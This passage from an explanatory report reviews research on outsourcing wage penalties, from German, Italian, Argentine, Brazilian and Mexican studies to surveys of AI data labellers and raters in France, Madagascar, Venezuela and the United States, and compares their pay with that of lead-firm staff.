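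These transfers are rare and may be unusual. Large, successful companies may be more likely to make them, in which case the typical loss is smaller than the loss measured here. But works councils may have negotiated some protection for the transferred staff, which would make the typical loss larger. Goldschmidt and Schmieder therefore also compared the pay of everyone in these occupations who had worked both in house and for a contractor. The same person earned about 9 percent less at a contractor. Cleaners lost 17 percent and guards 12 percent, while food and logistics workers lost only about 3 percent. These moves are harder to interpret because someone may join a contractor after a long spell of unemployment that would have lowered their pay anyway. The two methods have different weaknesses but give similar averages, which is reassuring.

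### Lower pay or less work

Giangregorio, Fana and Raitano (2026), in *The impact of domestic outsourcing on wages*, applied much the same method to Italian social security records. They followed people whom companies had transferred between 2013 and 2015, and added contractors in fields such as information technology, consulting and advertising. Before matching, outsourced workers earned roughly €17,700 a year, about a third less than the €26,100 in-house workers earned. But they had less schooling and were more likely to work part-time. When Giangregorio and colleagues paired about 134,000 outsourced workers with similar people at the companies they had left, the estimated annual pay penalty was about 12 percent, so most of the original gap reflected differences in the workers and their contracts.

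Weekly pay, adjusted to a full-time week, fell by about 6 percent, and the rest of the 12 percent fall in annual pay came from people working less during the year. The annual figure shows whether outsourcing makes people poorer, but the weekly figure is a better test of whether it lowers pay for equally skilled workers, because it leaves out differences in how much they worked.

In Germany the penalty grew with time, but in Italy it shrank, from about 13 percent of annual earnings after one year to about 5 percent after five. Giangregorio and colleagues suspect that some of this recovery is not real, because people with no earnings for a whole year drop out of the wage comparison, and those who lost most may be the likeliest to drop out. Five years after the transfer, outsourced workers were about 10 percentage points less likely to be employed than the comparison group. Some of that gap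 may come from the choice of comparison group, which included only people who had stayed with the same firm throughout. Earlier Italian research by Daruich and co-authors also found that much of the loss came from lost jobs.

The Italian records also show which collective agreement covers each worker, and several agreements often coexist in one industry. After a transfer, workers were about 6 percentage points more likely to be under an agreement that the researchers classed as weak. An agreement sets the minimum workers can demand, so this is close to seeing them lose a claim. But part of the result follows from the definition, because agreements written for subcontracted services were among those counted as weak.

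The pay penalty fell mostly on workers who moved to less knowledge-intensive contractors. In the main estimate, those who moved to knowledge-intensive contractors lost almost nothing, although another estimate put their loss at about 7 percent. This looks like evidence against the no-protection reading, but it is weak because the categories describe the contractor's industry rather than the worker's skill (a consulting firm also employs receptionists), and only about 1 percent of the matched workers had a university degree.

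### Half the premium

A transferred canteen worker is on the contractor's payroll and may have little contact with the lead firm. An agency also pays its own workers, but they work on the lead firm's premises, often beside its staff. Most countries' records show only the agency, so researchers cannot see which company the agency sent a worker to. Since 2008, Argentina has kept a register that links each worker to both the agency and the company where they work.

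In *Paying Outsourced Labor*, Drenik, Jäger and colleagues combined this register with social security records to compare people's pay as they moved between workplaces and between regular and agency jobs. They found that agency workers earned about 14 percent less than regular staff, after adjusting for differences between workers and between workplaces.

Drenik and colleagues also found that agency workers earn more at companies that pay their own staff well. If one company pays its regular staff 10 percent more than another pays equally able people, its agency workers earn 4.9 percent more than the other company's. They would earn 10 percent more if they shared fully in the premium, and the same at both companies if agencies paid a market rate. When a company raised its premium for regular staff over time, the premium for its agency workers rose by a little over a third as much.

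The agency workers got about half of the premium that insiders did. This counts against the strongest version of the relational account, in which outsiders have no claim at all on the lead firm's profits, as Tubaro and colleagues argue. It counts equally against the view that competition sets a single wage for agency labour. Being outside the payroll reduced the agency workers' share of the premium but did not exclude them completely.

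Drenik and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the sharing. People working side by side may resent large pay differences, and agencies charge a fee based on the worker's wage, so they gain when it rises. Argentine law also requires companies to treat agency workers no worse than regular staff in the same role. The researchers could not tell how much each reason mattered. They also had no information on occupations, so they could not check whether agency workers did the same jobs as regular staff. If companies kept the more demanding work for their own employees, some of the 14 percent would reflect that difference in work rather than a penalty for being outsourced.

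Giangregorio and colleagues ran a similar test in Italy and found almost no relation between the premiums of outsourced and in-house workers. They interpret this as evidence that outsourced Italian workers get none of the lead firm's rents. But their records do not include which client an outsourced worker serves, so the Italian figure does not measure the same thing as the Argentine one.

### When the worker doesn't move with the job

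Companies can also outsource a job by laying off the person who does it and buying the service elsewhere. In 1993 and 1994, Brazil made it easier for firms to outsource, which particularly affected security guards. Felix and Wong (2026), in *The Displacement Effects of Domestic Outsourcing*, found that Brazilian firms generally dismissed their guards and kept the rest of their staff. Unlike German companies, few transferred their guards to a contractor.

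The dismissed guards were as likely as before to have a job within five years, but many had changed occupation, and their wages stayed about 12 percent lower. Over their lifetimes, they lost 1.2 to 1.5 years' worth of their former earnings. The losses were concentrated among guards from high-wage firms, as one would expect if they had lost a firm wage premium.

The 12 percent is close to the German figure but measures something different. A former guard who now drives a delivery van is no longer doing the same job, and people often earn less after a layoff, whatever the reason. The Brazilian result is therefore better evidence of how outsourcing can affect a worker's earnings than of how working outside the lead firm affects pay for a particular job.

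In earlier work on the same reforms, Felix and Wong (2025) found that formal employment of guards rose, partly because more people moved into these jobs from informal work. Guards' average wage, adjusted for demographic characteristics, did not change. That average hides the losses of guards who were dismissed from well-paid positions at rich firms, but those losses alone leave out the people who got formal jobs that might not otherwise have existed.

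Contractors may also offer steadier work. Guo, Li and Wong (2026), in *Domestic Outsourcing and Employment Security*, found that outsourced cleaners and guards in Brazil were less likely to leave formal employment during their first few years in a job. The effect was larger in cities with more volatile demand for labour. A contractor with many clients can presumably send a guard to another building when one client cuts back. This benefit contrasts with the Italian result.

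### Who gains from the lower wage?

The French economy as a whole seems to have gained from outsourcing. In *Outsourcing, Inequality and Aggregate Output* (2021, revised 2025), Bilal and Lhuillier used French tax, customs and company records, mainly from 1996 to 2007. They found that contractor firms paid workers 14 percent less than other firms did, after adjusting for differences between individual workers. They then modelled the labour market to work out what would have happened without outsourcing.

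In the model, a productive firm that wants to grow has to offer higher wages to attract more staff, unless it buys labour from a contractor. Contractors are good at recruiting, but the estimates suggest their workers are only about half as efficient as the firm's own, so specialisation in the work itself does not explain why firms use them. Contractors help productive firms expand, which increases total output even though some of the work is done less efficiently.

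Bilal and Lhuillier estimate that outsourcing lowered the expected earnings of low-skilled service workers by 3.1 percent and raised total output by 1.8 percent. The loss is much smaller than 14 percent because many service workers never work for a contractor, and because outsourcing also creates jobs for them. Other workers gained from outsourcing, and a ban would reduce their earnings by 1.7 percent. Some of the benefit of cheaper cleaning therefore goes to people who remain on the lead firm's payroll.

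These totals depend on the model much more than the 14 percent penalty does. The model also does not include status or recognised claims, yet it still produces a penalty for outsourced workers from ordinary hiring frictions.

### Mexico's ban and the right to a share of profits

Mexico provides the reverse case. Its constitution gives employees a legal claim to a share of their employer's profits, and the rate is 10 percent before tax. Colonna and Aldeco (2024) explain in *Outsourcing, Labor Regulations and Profit-Sharing* that employers divide half of this money equally among eligible staff and the other half in proportion to their wages. Directors and managers are not eligible.

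The right to a share of profits applies only to the profits of the company that formally employs the worker. If a factory with 500 eligible workers makes a profit of 100 million pesos, it owes them 10 million pesos, an average of 20,000 each. If the owner then creates a second company to employ the same 500 people and hire them out to the factory for the same work, they are entitled to a share of only the second company's profit. If that profit is 1 million pesos, they are owed an average of 200 pesos each.

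Colonna and Aldeco found many factories that had production and costs but practically no employees, because their owners had outsourced the workforce. These made up two-thirds of the plants in their sample that used outsourcing and accounted for 89 percent of the outsourced workers. Concern about pay comparisons between colleagues can't explain this, since an owner who outsources everyone has no direct employees whose pay the outsourced workers could compare with their own. Colonna and Aldeco conclude that the main purpose of outsourcing was to avoid sharing profits.

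In April 2021, Mexico banned the outsourcing of a firm's core work and gave companies about three months to put the workers on their own payrolls. Firms could still buy specialised services such as cleaning, catering and security. The law also increased penalties and made the client and the staffing company jointly responsible for social security payments. Any effect on pay could therefore come from stricter enforcement as well as the change of employer.

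Estefan, Gerhard and colleagues (2024), in *Outsourcing Policy and Worker Outcomes*, compared factories that had used outsourcing with factories that had not, before and after the ban. They concluded that the ban raised wages without reducing employment, but somewhat reduced investment and firm survival. Most of those reductions disappeared in the April 2026 revision (Estefan, Gerhard and colleagues, 2026), which added several years of data and defined the affected factories differently.

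| Outcome | January 2024 version | April 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per worker | Up 10 percent in annual data, 35 percent in monthly data | Up 16.4 percent by 2024 |
| Total labour cost | Assumed to have risen | No clear change |
| Investment | Down 2.8 percent | No clear change |
| Chance that a factory closes | Up 1 percentage point | No clear change |
| Total employment | No fall | No clear change |

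The wage figures are not directly comparable because the 2024 estimates describe a factory that had outsourced its entire staff, whereas the 2026 estimates describe the average factory that had outsourced anyone. The more important difference is in the conclusion about labour cost. In 2024, Estefan and colleagues reasoned that higher wages had made labour more expensive, and that owners had responded by investing less or closing. When they measured the cost in the revision, they found that factories' payments to workers rose by 22.1 percent of earlier labour costs, while payments to staffing companies fell by 24.6 percent of those costs, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

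The higher pay could still come at the owner's expense. According to the revised paper, staffing companies often inflated their invoices so that the client could claim larger tax deductions, then returned part of the money to the client in cash. An owner who lost those payments was worse off even if the recorded cost of labour stayed the same.

The 16.4 percent pay increase is also less certain than it looks. Social security payments and ordinary pay and benefits each account for a little over 7 points, and profit sharing for another 3. (Estefan and colleagues estimated the parts separately, so they add up to slightly more than the total.) Outsourcing had been growing for years before the ban, and factories that used it may already have been changing differently from the rest. To allow for this, the researchers calculated a wider range of possible effects. The range runs from a fall of 6.1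 percent to a rise of 39.6 percent for total pay, and from a fall of 25 percent to a rise of 22 percent for labour cost, so a large increase in labour cost is possible. Only the rise in social security payments is clearly above zero on this test.

Estefan and colleagues also followed individual workers, using an approach modelled on the German study. They looked for groups of ten or more workers who moved from a service company to a manufacturer between July and September 2021, and matched them with people whom manufacturers had employed directly all along. The transferred workers' wages jumped in the month they moved and averaged 10.4 percent higher through the end of 2023. This gain, nearly the opposite of the loss in the German study, came mostly from a higher firm wage premium.

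This result also has a weakness, because it relies on the wages that employers reported to the social security authority. Many staffing companies had reported only the minimum wage and paid the rest in bonuses and grocery vouchers, which did not count toward the reported wage. If a factory took over such a worker and reported the full amount, the recorded wage would rise even if take-home pay stayed the same. The worker would still gain, because Mexican pensions depend on the reported wage, but by less than the recorded increase.

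Colonna and Aldeco found a much smaller increase in workers' total compensation, about 2 percent. They focused on factories that had outsourced nearly all their workers, and counted wages and profit sharing but not social security payments. After the ban, these factories began to share profits, but their wages grew slightly more slowly than elsewhere. Total employment fell at factories that had outsourced only some of their staff.

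The two teams agree that workers got their share of profits back and that factories which had outsourced everyone did not cut jobs. They disagree about ordinary wages. Estefan and colleagues found that salaries and benefits rose, while Colonna and Aldeco found that employers recovered some of the cost of profit sharing by holding wages down. If Colonna and Aldeco are right, an employer who has to recognise one claim to pay can recover part of the cost by holding down another part of workers' pay.

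Mexico's ban comes close to a test that would separate legitimacy from bargaining power. Afterward, the workers had the same skills, did the same jobs and were presumably about as easy to replace, but the claims they could make on the factory had changed. However, they also gained power, because they could now bargain with the factory through a union and hold it responsible for unfair dismissal.

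### Data work that was never in house

These studies give good evidence that outsourcing lowers pay for equally skilled cleaners, guards, canteen staff and factory workers, typically by roughly 6 to 15 percent. None of them followed people who label images or grade an AI model's answers. Many of these people have never worked for the lead firm, so they have no earlier wage there to compare with their present one. Giangregorio and colleagues point out that their method misses services that a company has always bought from outside. Their records and the German ones also exclude the self-employed, and therefore most people who find data work through platforms.

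Outsourced workers can be paid less than equally skilled employees of the lead firm even if they never worked there themselves. Comparisons between contractors' staff and other workers, such as the 9 percent gap in Germany and the 14 percent gap in France, are therefore a better guide to data work than evidence from workers who were transferred. But many firms still employed their own cleaners, so researchers could see what in-house cleaners earned. If a lead firm employs no labellers, researchers can only guess what it would pay them. The firm might also have bought less labelling, or automated more of it, at that wage.

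The penalty may be larger in remote data work, for two reasons. First, Argentine agency workers were in the same building as the regular staff, and the law required companies to treat them equally. A labeller working from home for a platform may not know any of the lead firm's employees, who may not know that the labeller exists. If fairness among colleagues is what gave the Argentine workers half of the premium, remote workers should get less. Second, the German and Brazilian losses were greatest among people who had left large or high-wage employers, and the leading AI companies pay their own staff very well. It is unclear, though, whether these companies would pay a labeller a similar premium. German employers extended theirs to cleaners almost in full, but a company made up mostly of engineers may not.

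Mexico's ban on outsourcing would be hard to apply to AI data work. It covered people who worked on the firm's own premises, under one country's labour law, and whose employer could move them from one domestic payroll to another. A right to share profits like Mexico's would do little for a contractor's employee in Kenya unless the law could bind a lead firm in California.

These studies all compare workers within one country, so their percentages don't apply to pay gaps between countries. Suppose a contractor's labeller in Kenya earned $2 an hour and an equally skilled employee of the lead firm in California earned $20. A 15 percent penalty for working for a contractor in California would lower the wage there to $17, which accounts for $3 of the $18 gap. The other $15 would need a different explanation.

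## What did the study of data workers in France, Madagascar and Venezuela find?

Between 2018 and 2022, Tubaro and colleagues surveyed and interviewed data workers who were already outside the lead firm, rather than using payroll records to track people moving into or out of it. They concentrated on French and Spanish speakers because most earlier research had looked at English-speaking countries.

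Tubaro and colleagues attribute outsiders' disadvantage to their exclusion from the lead firm's resources, so they expected to find it among both employees and freelancers. They expected a greater disadvantage where the work went abroad, based on theories of global value chains in which a few powerful buyers make suppliers in poorer countries compete with each other.

| Place | Questionnaires | Interviews | Fieldwork | How the researchers reached workers |
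|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 908 | 92, including some with tech companies and data suppliers | 2018–19 | Mostly through one French platform |
| Madagascar | 294 | 215, of which 180 with workers | 2020–22 | Mostly through local data companies |
| Spain and Latin America | 2,428 | 58, all with workers | 2020–22 | Through two international platforms |

The last row covers Spain and 17 Latin American countries, so Venezuela is only a small part of it. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues, 2024) reports 283 questionnaires and 19 interviews from Venezuela. In France and Latin America, people answered the questionnaire as a paid task on the platform. This was a practical way to find them, but it missed anyone who had already stopped using the platform or lost access to it.

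### Working alone in France

A company that buys data work from strangers has an arm's-length tie with them. The two sides agree a price and owe each other nothing afterwards. In an embedded tie, the company and its supplier deal with each other over a long period, share information and come to trust each other. Arm's-length buying lets a company find and drop thousands of people quickly, while embedded ties suit work that needs discussion or secrecy. Tubaro and colleagues extend the distinction to workers. An embedded worker has regular contact with a boss and colleagues, which should bring clearer instructions and steadier work.

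The French workers mostly had neither. They worked at home, often without knowing any clients, managers or fellow workers. Just over two-thirds had another job. Few did data work full time, because the pay was too low and irregular for the French cost of living. Casilli and colleagues add that most were women, often with children, and that more than one in five lived below the poverty line.

Much of the work was preparation, such as recording sentences, removing names from CVs or tagging objects in pictures. Arm's-length ties are enough for this, since the client mainly wants volume and variety and can reveal very little about the product. Workers who don't know what the product is will find it hard to claim a share of its profits. In *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, which first set out the three functions of data work, Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) quote a worker who had to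 circle tomatoes in photographs of salads and had no idea why.

Verification is more delicate because the worker may see or hear private material. One French transcriber in the 2020 article listened to short recordings of people talking to a voice assistant and corrected the software's transcripts. Companies often buy such work through a chain of intermediaries. In one case that Tubaro and colleagues traced, a worker in France checked a voice assistant for an American company that had gone through a Chinese platform. The platform advertised the job on a Japanese website and recruited through a Spanish subcontractor, while an Italian contractor managed the daily work.

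Tubaro and colleagues call this arrangement "deep labour", after the layers of a deep learning system. It combines both sorts of tie, since workers get training and supervision but usually no employment contract. Tubaro's earlier article, *Disembedded or Deeply Embedded?* (2021), associates such chains with "both stronger constraints and higher rewards" than simple platform work, even though each extra company presumably needs some of the lead firm's payment, which should leave less for the worker. Pay therefore depends on more than whether someone works outside the lead firm. The type of work may explain the higher rewards, because a client that needs discretion and accuracy has reason to pay for them.

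### Shop cameras watched from Antananarivo

In Madagascar, internet connections are too expensive for most people to do data work from home. The researchers mainly met people working for small companies in and around Antananarivo, the capital. Madagascar has many French-speaking graduates and has sold call-centre and other office services to French companies since the 1990s, later adding data work.

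One of these contracts involved a French start-up that the researchers call AIView. It sold software to detect shoplifters through a shop's existing cameras and alert staff by phone. Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli (2023), in *The problem with annotation*, found that people in Madagascar detected the thefts. They received six- to eight-second clips almost live and had less than a minute to spot a theft. Their shifts covered nights and weekends. The researchers suspected that the software could pick out human figures but could not tell whether someone was stealing.

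This is a clear case of impersonation, though the same team also labelled stored videos to train the software and checked one another's labels. The three functions are therefore kinds of task, and one person may do all of them in a day. Impersonation isn't always fraud, since a company may have people do a job by hand while it collects the examples needed to automate the work. Le Ludec et al. (2025), in *Who makes the images legible?*, returned to AIView and compared it with a surveillance system for public spaces. They concluded that automatic surveillance "always relies on human mediators", which suggests that the need for people was more than a start-up's temporary problem.

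Secrecy helps explain why AIView used a contractor with offices and supervisors. Anonymous crowd workers might disclose what they were doing, and they would be hard to train. In Madagascar, Tubaro and colleagues found verification only at formally registered data companies, while preparation and impersonation also took place at informal businesses, some run from living rooms. In general, the more a task required trust or knowledge of the client's product, the less likely a company was to buy it on an open marketplace.

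Tubaro and colleagues also think secrecy lowers pay, because a public that believes in full automation can't appreciate the workers' labour. This fits the theory, because nobody can accept a claim from a worker they don't know exists. But the start-up that negotiated the price knew who was watching the cameras. If secrecy lowers pay, it probably does so by sparing the company pressure from customers, campaigners or its own staff.

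Two of the researchers report in *How low-paid workers in Madagascar power French tech's AI ambitions*, published in The Conversation, that data workers in Madagascar mostly earned €96 to €126 a month, and that team supervisors earned eight to ten times as much. Le Ludec and colleagues had estimated a narrower range, from $50 a month for a basic data worker to $200 for a manager. The size of the gap is uncertain, but in both estimates pay differs widely among people who all work outside the lead firm.

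The client could probably have afforded to pay more. Le Ludec and colleagues also studied a start-up whose canteen checkout recognises the food on a tray, and put the cost of annotation at 1 to 5 percent of the cost of an AI project. Doubling the workers' pay would add at most 5 percent to the total, even if they received all the money spent on annotation. Their pay was close to what other outsourcing jobs in Madagascar offered. The bargaining formula predicts this for workers who get almost none of the surplus, but ordinary competition between employers would produce the same result, so we can't tell from the Malagasy wage which explanation is right.

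### A ten percent quota for Venezuelans

Venezuelans found data work through international platforms, usually from home. Their country's economy had collapsed in the mid-2010s, and the platforms paid in dollars. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) reports that three-quarters of the Venezuelans surveyed relied on data work as their main income, compared with about a third of Argentines and Brazilians. The Venezuelans earned an average of $70 a month from it. The average Venezuelan wage was $138, but the figures aren't directly comparable because people put very different amounts of time into platform work.

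Some tasks paid very little. Solving a thousand captchas, the puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors, paid between 50 cents and $1.50. A set of selfies for a face recognition system paid $3 to $5, and the workers who took them worried about where the pictures might end up. Slow internet connections and old computers kept many Venezuelans from getting better tasks.

At the time of the interviews, one platform had limited Venezuelans to 10 percent of the tasks in each international project, both to diversify its workforce and in response to complaints about the quality of Venezuelan work. The quota was temporary, but while it lasted, workers had to race to submit their answers before the tasks ran out, and slower ones lost their place. Tubaro and colleagues blame the quality problems on power cuts and poor equipment. Many workers also believed that they earned less than Colombians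 for the same tasks, but the study has no pay records to check this.

In relational inequality theory, the quota is a case of social closure because it restricted people by nationality regardless of their individual records. An economist might call it statistical discrimination, meaning that the platform used nationality as an easy way to estimate quality. A platform interested only in quality would have good reason to exempt a Venezuelan with a fast connection and an excellent record once it had seen that record, but a platform concerned with the mix of nationalities would not. This platform gave both reasons, so both may have motivated the quota. The workers it separated were all outside the lead firm, so the quota is better evidence that nationality affects access to data work than that working outside the lead firm lowers pay.

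Almost two-thirds of the Venezuelans had a university degree, often in engineering or computing. Tubaro argues in *Learners in the loop* (2022) that data workers use real and sometimes advanced skills that their clients fail to recognise. The Latin American survey suggests that Venezuelans used their training mainly to get and keep work. They wrote scripts to get around the quota, automated repetitive steps and disguised their location, for which they could lose their accounts. They shared these methods with one another online. An engineer who earns a dollar for a thousand captchas is badly paid, but the client isn't using their engineering skills. The case is therefore little evidence for or against the no-protection reading, which concerns outsiders whose skills the lead firm uses.

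### What an employment contract changed

Unlike platform workers, the Malagasy workers had employment contracts. These brought steadier pay than a freelancer's, computers supplied by the employer, and the chance to learn from colleagues. Contractors that negotiated large orders also had a little bargaining power. But Casilli and colleagues found that about half of a worker's pay was a performance bonus, and Tubaro and colleagues describe late payments and wages that lagged behind inflation.

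The contract entitled workers to a share of what their employer earned, but the employer had little to share. Local companies competed for French clients, who controlled the work closely and left few management posts to local people. One founder of the canteen start-up told Le Ludec and colleagues that he liked to keep a hand on "almost-employees". The start-up could direct these workers much as it did its own staff, without owing them the same pay or benefits.

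The French freelancers had no dealings with the client at all, and data work was too small a part of their income for most of them to spend time organising. The Venezuelans depended on the work much more and helped one another more, but they had the least power over clients. Even reporting a technical fault could take so much effort that some gave up.

Employees and freelancers were both excluded from the lead firm's resources, but the employees had an employer that was itself poor and dependent, while the freelancers had no employer to turn to. Reclassifying freelancers as employees of an intermediary could therefore make their income steadier without giving them any claim on the lead firm. Tubaro and colleagues recommend combining reclassification with other measures, including due diligence laws that make large companies answer for conditions at their suppliers. This combination can be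 justified without knowing the size of a pay penalty.

The interviews are less clear about what causes low pay. According to the theory, outsiders earn little because they can't make claims. But Tubaro and colleagues also say that low pay in France discouraged commitment, and with it any sense of being entitled to the client's surplus, which would mean that low pay keeps workers from making claims. Each could reinforce the other, and researchers would have to follow the same workers through a pay rise or a successful campaign for recognition to learn which came first.

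### No insiders to compare with

Tubaro and colleagues found conditions consistent with a pay penalty for working outside the lead firm, but they did not estimate one. They had no matched group of lead-firm employees for comparison. Their article gives rates for a few tasks but no average pay for any of the three countries, and it doesn't report what lead firms paid their own staff for similar work.

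People inside the lead firm sometimes do data work. The 2020 article by Tubaro and colleagues describes Julie Desk, a French start-up that sold an automated assistant for scheduling meetings. Its creators spent eight months answering customers' requests by hand before the software existed, and the company later had operators check the software's replies. Founders are a poor comparison for hired workers because they own part of the company. But if a similar company employed some operators directly and hired others through a contractor in the same city, researchers could compare their pay for the same task.

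Comparing the three countries can't isolate the effect of working outside the lead firm. Tubaro and colleagues classify them by distance from the lead firm and by how embedded the workers are. France is near but mostly disembedded, Madagascar is distant but embedded, and Venezuela is distant and mostly disembedded. The study has no case of a contractor's office near the lead firm, where people have colleagues and contracts but still work outside it. Without that case, comparing French and Malagasy workers mixes differences between countries with differences between types of intermediary. The researchers also say their sources differ too much for a strict comparison between countries.

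Comparing clients within Madagascar, as Drenik and colleagues did for agency workers in Argentina, might have been more informative. If Malagasy annotators with similar experience earned the same whether their client was rich or struggling, that would be better evidence that they had no share in its rents. AIView may also have paid its own staff little premium, which would mean the Malagasy workers missed out on less by working outside the firm. It had about 50 employees in 2022, and a young company may be spending investors' money without making a profit.

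The fieldwork also ended in the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, before the rapid growth in paid work writing and grading chatbot answers. The study therefore provides little evidence about the professionals whom expert marketplaces now recruit. Older kinds of data work have continued, however. Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025), in *Data Work in Egypt*, surveyed platform workers who still labelled images, transcribed recordings and clicked "like" on social media posts. These workers earned an average of $1.22 an hour, slightly more than the researchers' figure of $1.01 for the Egyptian average, although most had a degree and might have expected to earn more than average. Some had also worked for Outlier, a newer platform that recruits people to train chatbots.

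## How large are the gaps between AI companies' own staff and the contractors who train their models?

The median employee of Alphabet, Google's parent company, received about $332,000 in 2024, including shares, according to its filing with American regulators. A 2025 survey of data workers in the United States, some of whom rate the output of Google's products, found median earnings of $22,620 a year. The Alphabet figure is almost fifteen times as high, but we can't attribute much of that gap to working outside the lead firm.

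Part of the pay gap comes from hours. The median worker in the survey earned $15 an hour and had 29 paid hours a week. At 40 hours a week, that wage would come to $31,200 a year, which would lower the ratio to between ten and eleven.

Most of the rest probably comes from occupation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lead firm pays its engineers $120 an hour and would pay raters $24, while a contractor pays its engineers $90 and its raters $18. Outsiders in both jobs earn 25 percent less than insiders, but the contractor's rater earns 85 percent less than the lead firm's engineer. That larger gap combines the penalty for being an outsider with the difference in pay between engineering and rating, and the difference between the jobs accounts for far more of it.

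Company filings can't separate the effect of working outside the lead firm from the effect of skill. US pay disclosure rules leave out workers whom an unrelated company employs and pays, so Alphabet's reported median pay doesn't cover raters who work for its contractors. The median also doesn't show what Alphabet would pay a rater on its own payroll.

But adjusting for occupation can hide part of the effect of working outside the lead firm. Managers may classify rating as low-skilled because outsiders do it. An outsider who can't apply for better jobs at the lead firm also loses the raises that would have come with them. A relational theorist would count both as consequences of the firm's boundary, but comparing two raters' hourly wages would miss them.

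### Paid and unpaid hours

The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) released the survey that September in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report it produced with TechEquity, an advocacy group that campaigns on contract work in the technology industry. The union (AWU-CWA) belongs to the Communications Workers of America and organises both Google's employees and its contractors. Between April and July 2025, the two groups collected 160 questionnaires and interviewed 15 of the respondents for about an hour each.

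Union members tested the questionnaire before the researchers posted it on social media and circulated it through workers' networks. This method is likely to reach people who follow the union's campaigns or have a grievance, so the survey is better evidence that a practice exists than of how common it is. Respondents named 28 intermediaries, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

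| Type of contract with the intermediary | Share of respondents | Median hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Part-time employee | 45 percent | $14.60 |
| Full-time employee | 36 percent | $21.00 |
| Independent contractor | 19 percent | $20.50 |

Full-time employees and independent contractors earned almost the same hourly rate, which fits Tubaro and colleagues' view that the type of contract matters less than being outside the lead firm. But the contractors' figure comes from only 21 people, and part-time employees earned about 30 percent less than full-time employees, although both groups worked for intermediaries. This gap is larger than most of the outsourcing penalties economists have measured.

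The hourly rate also leaves out time spent waiting for tasks. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers, and about a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30 percent said they earned anything for this time. At the median of 29 paid hours and $15 an hour, three unpaid hours of waiting would reduce the effective wage to $13.59, and eight would reduce it to $11.76. Of the 22 people who had worked out their own effective wage, 73 percent believed it had fallen below the legal minimum at some point.

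The type of contract mattered more for unpaid training. More than half of the independent contractors had trained without pay, compared with a tenth of full-time employees. Just over half of all respondents said they received nothing for taking the tests that qualify people for a project, and passing one does not guarantee work.

Some intermediaries also pay for the estimated time a task takes rather than the actual time. A Telus worker described reviewing videos for Google against an estimate of five minutes each, so someone who spends ten minutes on a video to judge it properly earns half the nominal rate. On Outlier, Scale AI's platform, some tasks expire after an hour or two, and a worker who hasn't finished by then loses all the pay for that task.

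An earlier study, reported by TIME, found the same pattern among 250 workers from many countries on the five platforms that AI companies relied on most. They spent 26.8 percent of their working time on unpaid activities such as looking for tasks. Including that time, they earned an average of $2.15 an hour, which implies about $2.94 for each paid hour. A lead firm's salaried employees normally get paid while they wait for work or attend training, so comparing hourly rates understates how much less outsiders earn for their time.

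Flexibility may explain some of the low pay. Respondents valued working from home and choosing their hours, and 34 percent had a disability. One interviewee had caught COVID three times in a previous job on a university campus and moved to online rating to avoid another infection. But 85 percent of respondents had to stay available when there were no tasks, so they had less freedom than the job seems to offer. Only three of the 42 people who answered a question about disability accommodations had any.

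### Google's raters on different payrolls

A rater may compare two versions of a search results page, or check a chatbot's answer for accuracy and tone. Google buys this work from several intermediaries, so researchers can compare people who do similar jobs for the same lead firm.

Telus pays the least of the contracting firms for which figures are available. Kirn Gill II, who rates search results for Google, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that Telus paid between $12 and $14 an hour in the United States. Gill earned $14 in Missouri, where the minimum wage was $13.75. Some of Google's search raters had earned as little as $10 before a pay rise in 2023. As in Madagascar, pay this low could result either from workers getting almost no share of the surplus or from ordinary competition.

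GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Hitachi, pays more and has separate grades. In September 2025, the Guardian reported starting rates of $16 an hour for its generalist raters and $21 for its "super raters", who have specialist knowledge or advanced degrees. Super raters therefore started on about 30 percent more, although both groups worked outside Google.

GlobalLogic employs some raters directly and gets others through at least seven subcontractors. WIRED reported the same month that super raters on GlobalLogic's own payroll earned $28 to $32 an hour, while subcontracted ones earned $18 to $22 for the same work. The midpoint of the subcontracted range is a third lower.

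This comparison is unusually close to like-for-like because the client, job title and country are the same. It supports the equal-skill reading, but the figures are ranges that journalists gathered without adjusting for experience, and GlobalLogic may have hired its most capable raters directly. More importantly, Google employed neither group. The comparison shows that raters one contract further from Google were paid less, but it can't show how much raters lose by working outside Google.

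Benefits differed too. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, temporary staff at subcontractors often got no paid holidays, and independent contractors there got no paid time off, even when they were ill. One subcontracted rater listed sick pay and days off among the things that "even GlobalLogic employees get". Another said that subcontracted staff had lost free access to online courses, while full-time employees kept it and could study between projects. AWU-CWA and TechEquity suggest that GlobalLogic uses several subcontractors to make them bid against one another. That would largely match Weil's account of how lead firms treat their contractors.

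The best available figure for the pay gap between lead firms' own employees and contract workers covers the whole American technology industry. TechEquity's *Inside Tech's Shadow Workforce* (2024) reports that contract workers earned an average of 75 cents for every dollar that direct employees earned. The figure comes from the group's 2022 research on people who work for a technology company through a third party, from janitors and security officers to content moderators and software engineers. If contract workers are more likely than direct employees to be janitors and less likely to be engineers, some of the 25 percent gap comes from occupation. TechEquity describes the gap as unequal pay for equal work, which may be true of many of these workers, but an industry-wide average can't establish it.

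Counting benefits would widen the gap. A third of the contract workers in the 2022 survey received none, whereas only 13 percent of directly employed technology workers lacked health insurance and 11 percent lacked paid time off. According to TechEquity, benefits make up 29.4 percent of what private American employers spend on an employee. That adds about 42 percent to base pay (29.4 divided by the remaining 70.6), not the 30 percent TechEquity reports. If a direct employee gets $1 in wages and 42 cents in benefits, a contract worker with 75 cents and no benefits receives little more than half as much in total. This is an extreme case, since American employers have to pay some social insurance for anyone they employ, including agency staff. The comparison also leaves out company shares, which TechEquity says contract workers don't get.

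The same research found that a manager at the technology company directs the contract worker's daily tasks, while the agency decides pay and benefits. This arrangement would make it difficult for even a valued worker to claim higher pay, because the agency seldom sees the work and the manager who knows how good it is has no power over the wage.

### The price of an hour in Nairobi

A contractor may pay its workers little because the lead firm pays it little, or because it keeps most of what it receives. To tell which, we need to know the contract price as well as the wages, but companies rarely disclose it. An exception is the price OpenAI paid Sama, a data-labelling company based in San Francisco with offices in Kenya and Uganda.

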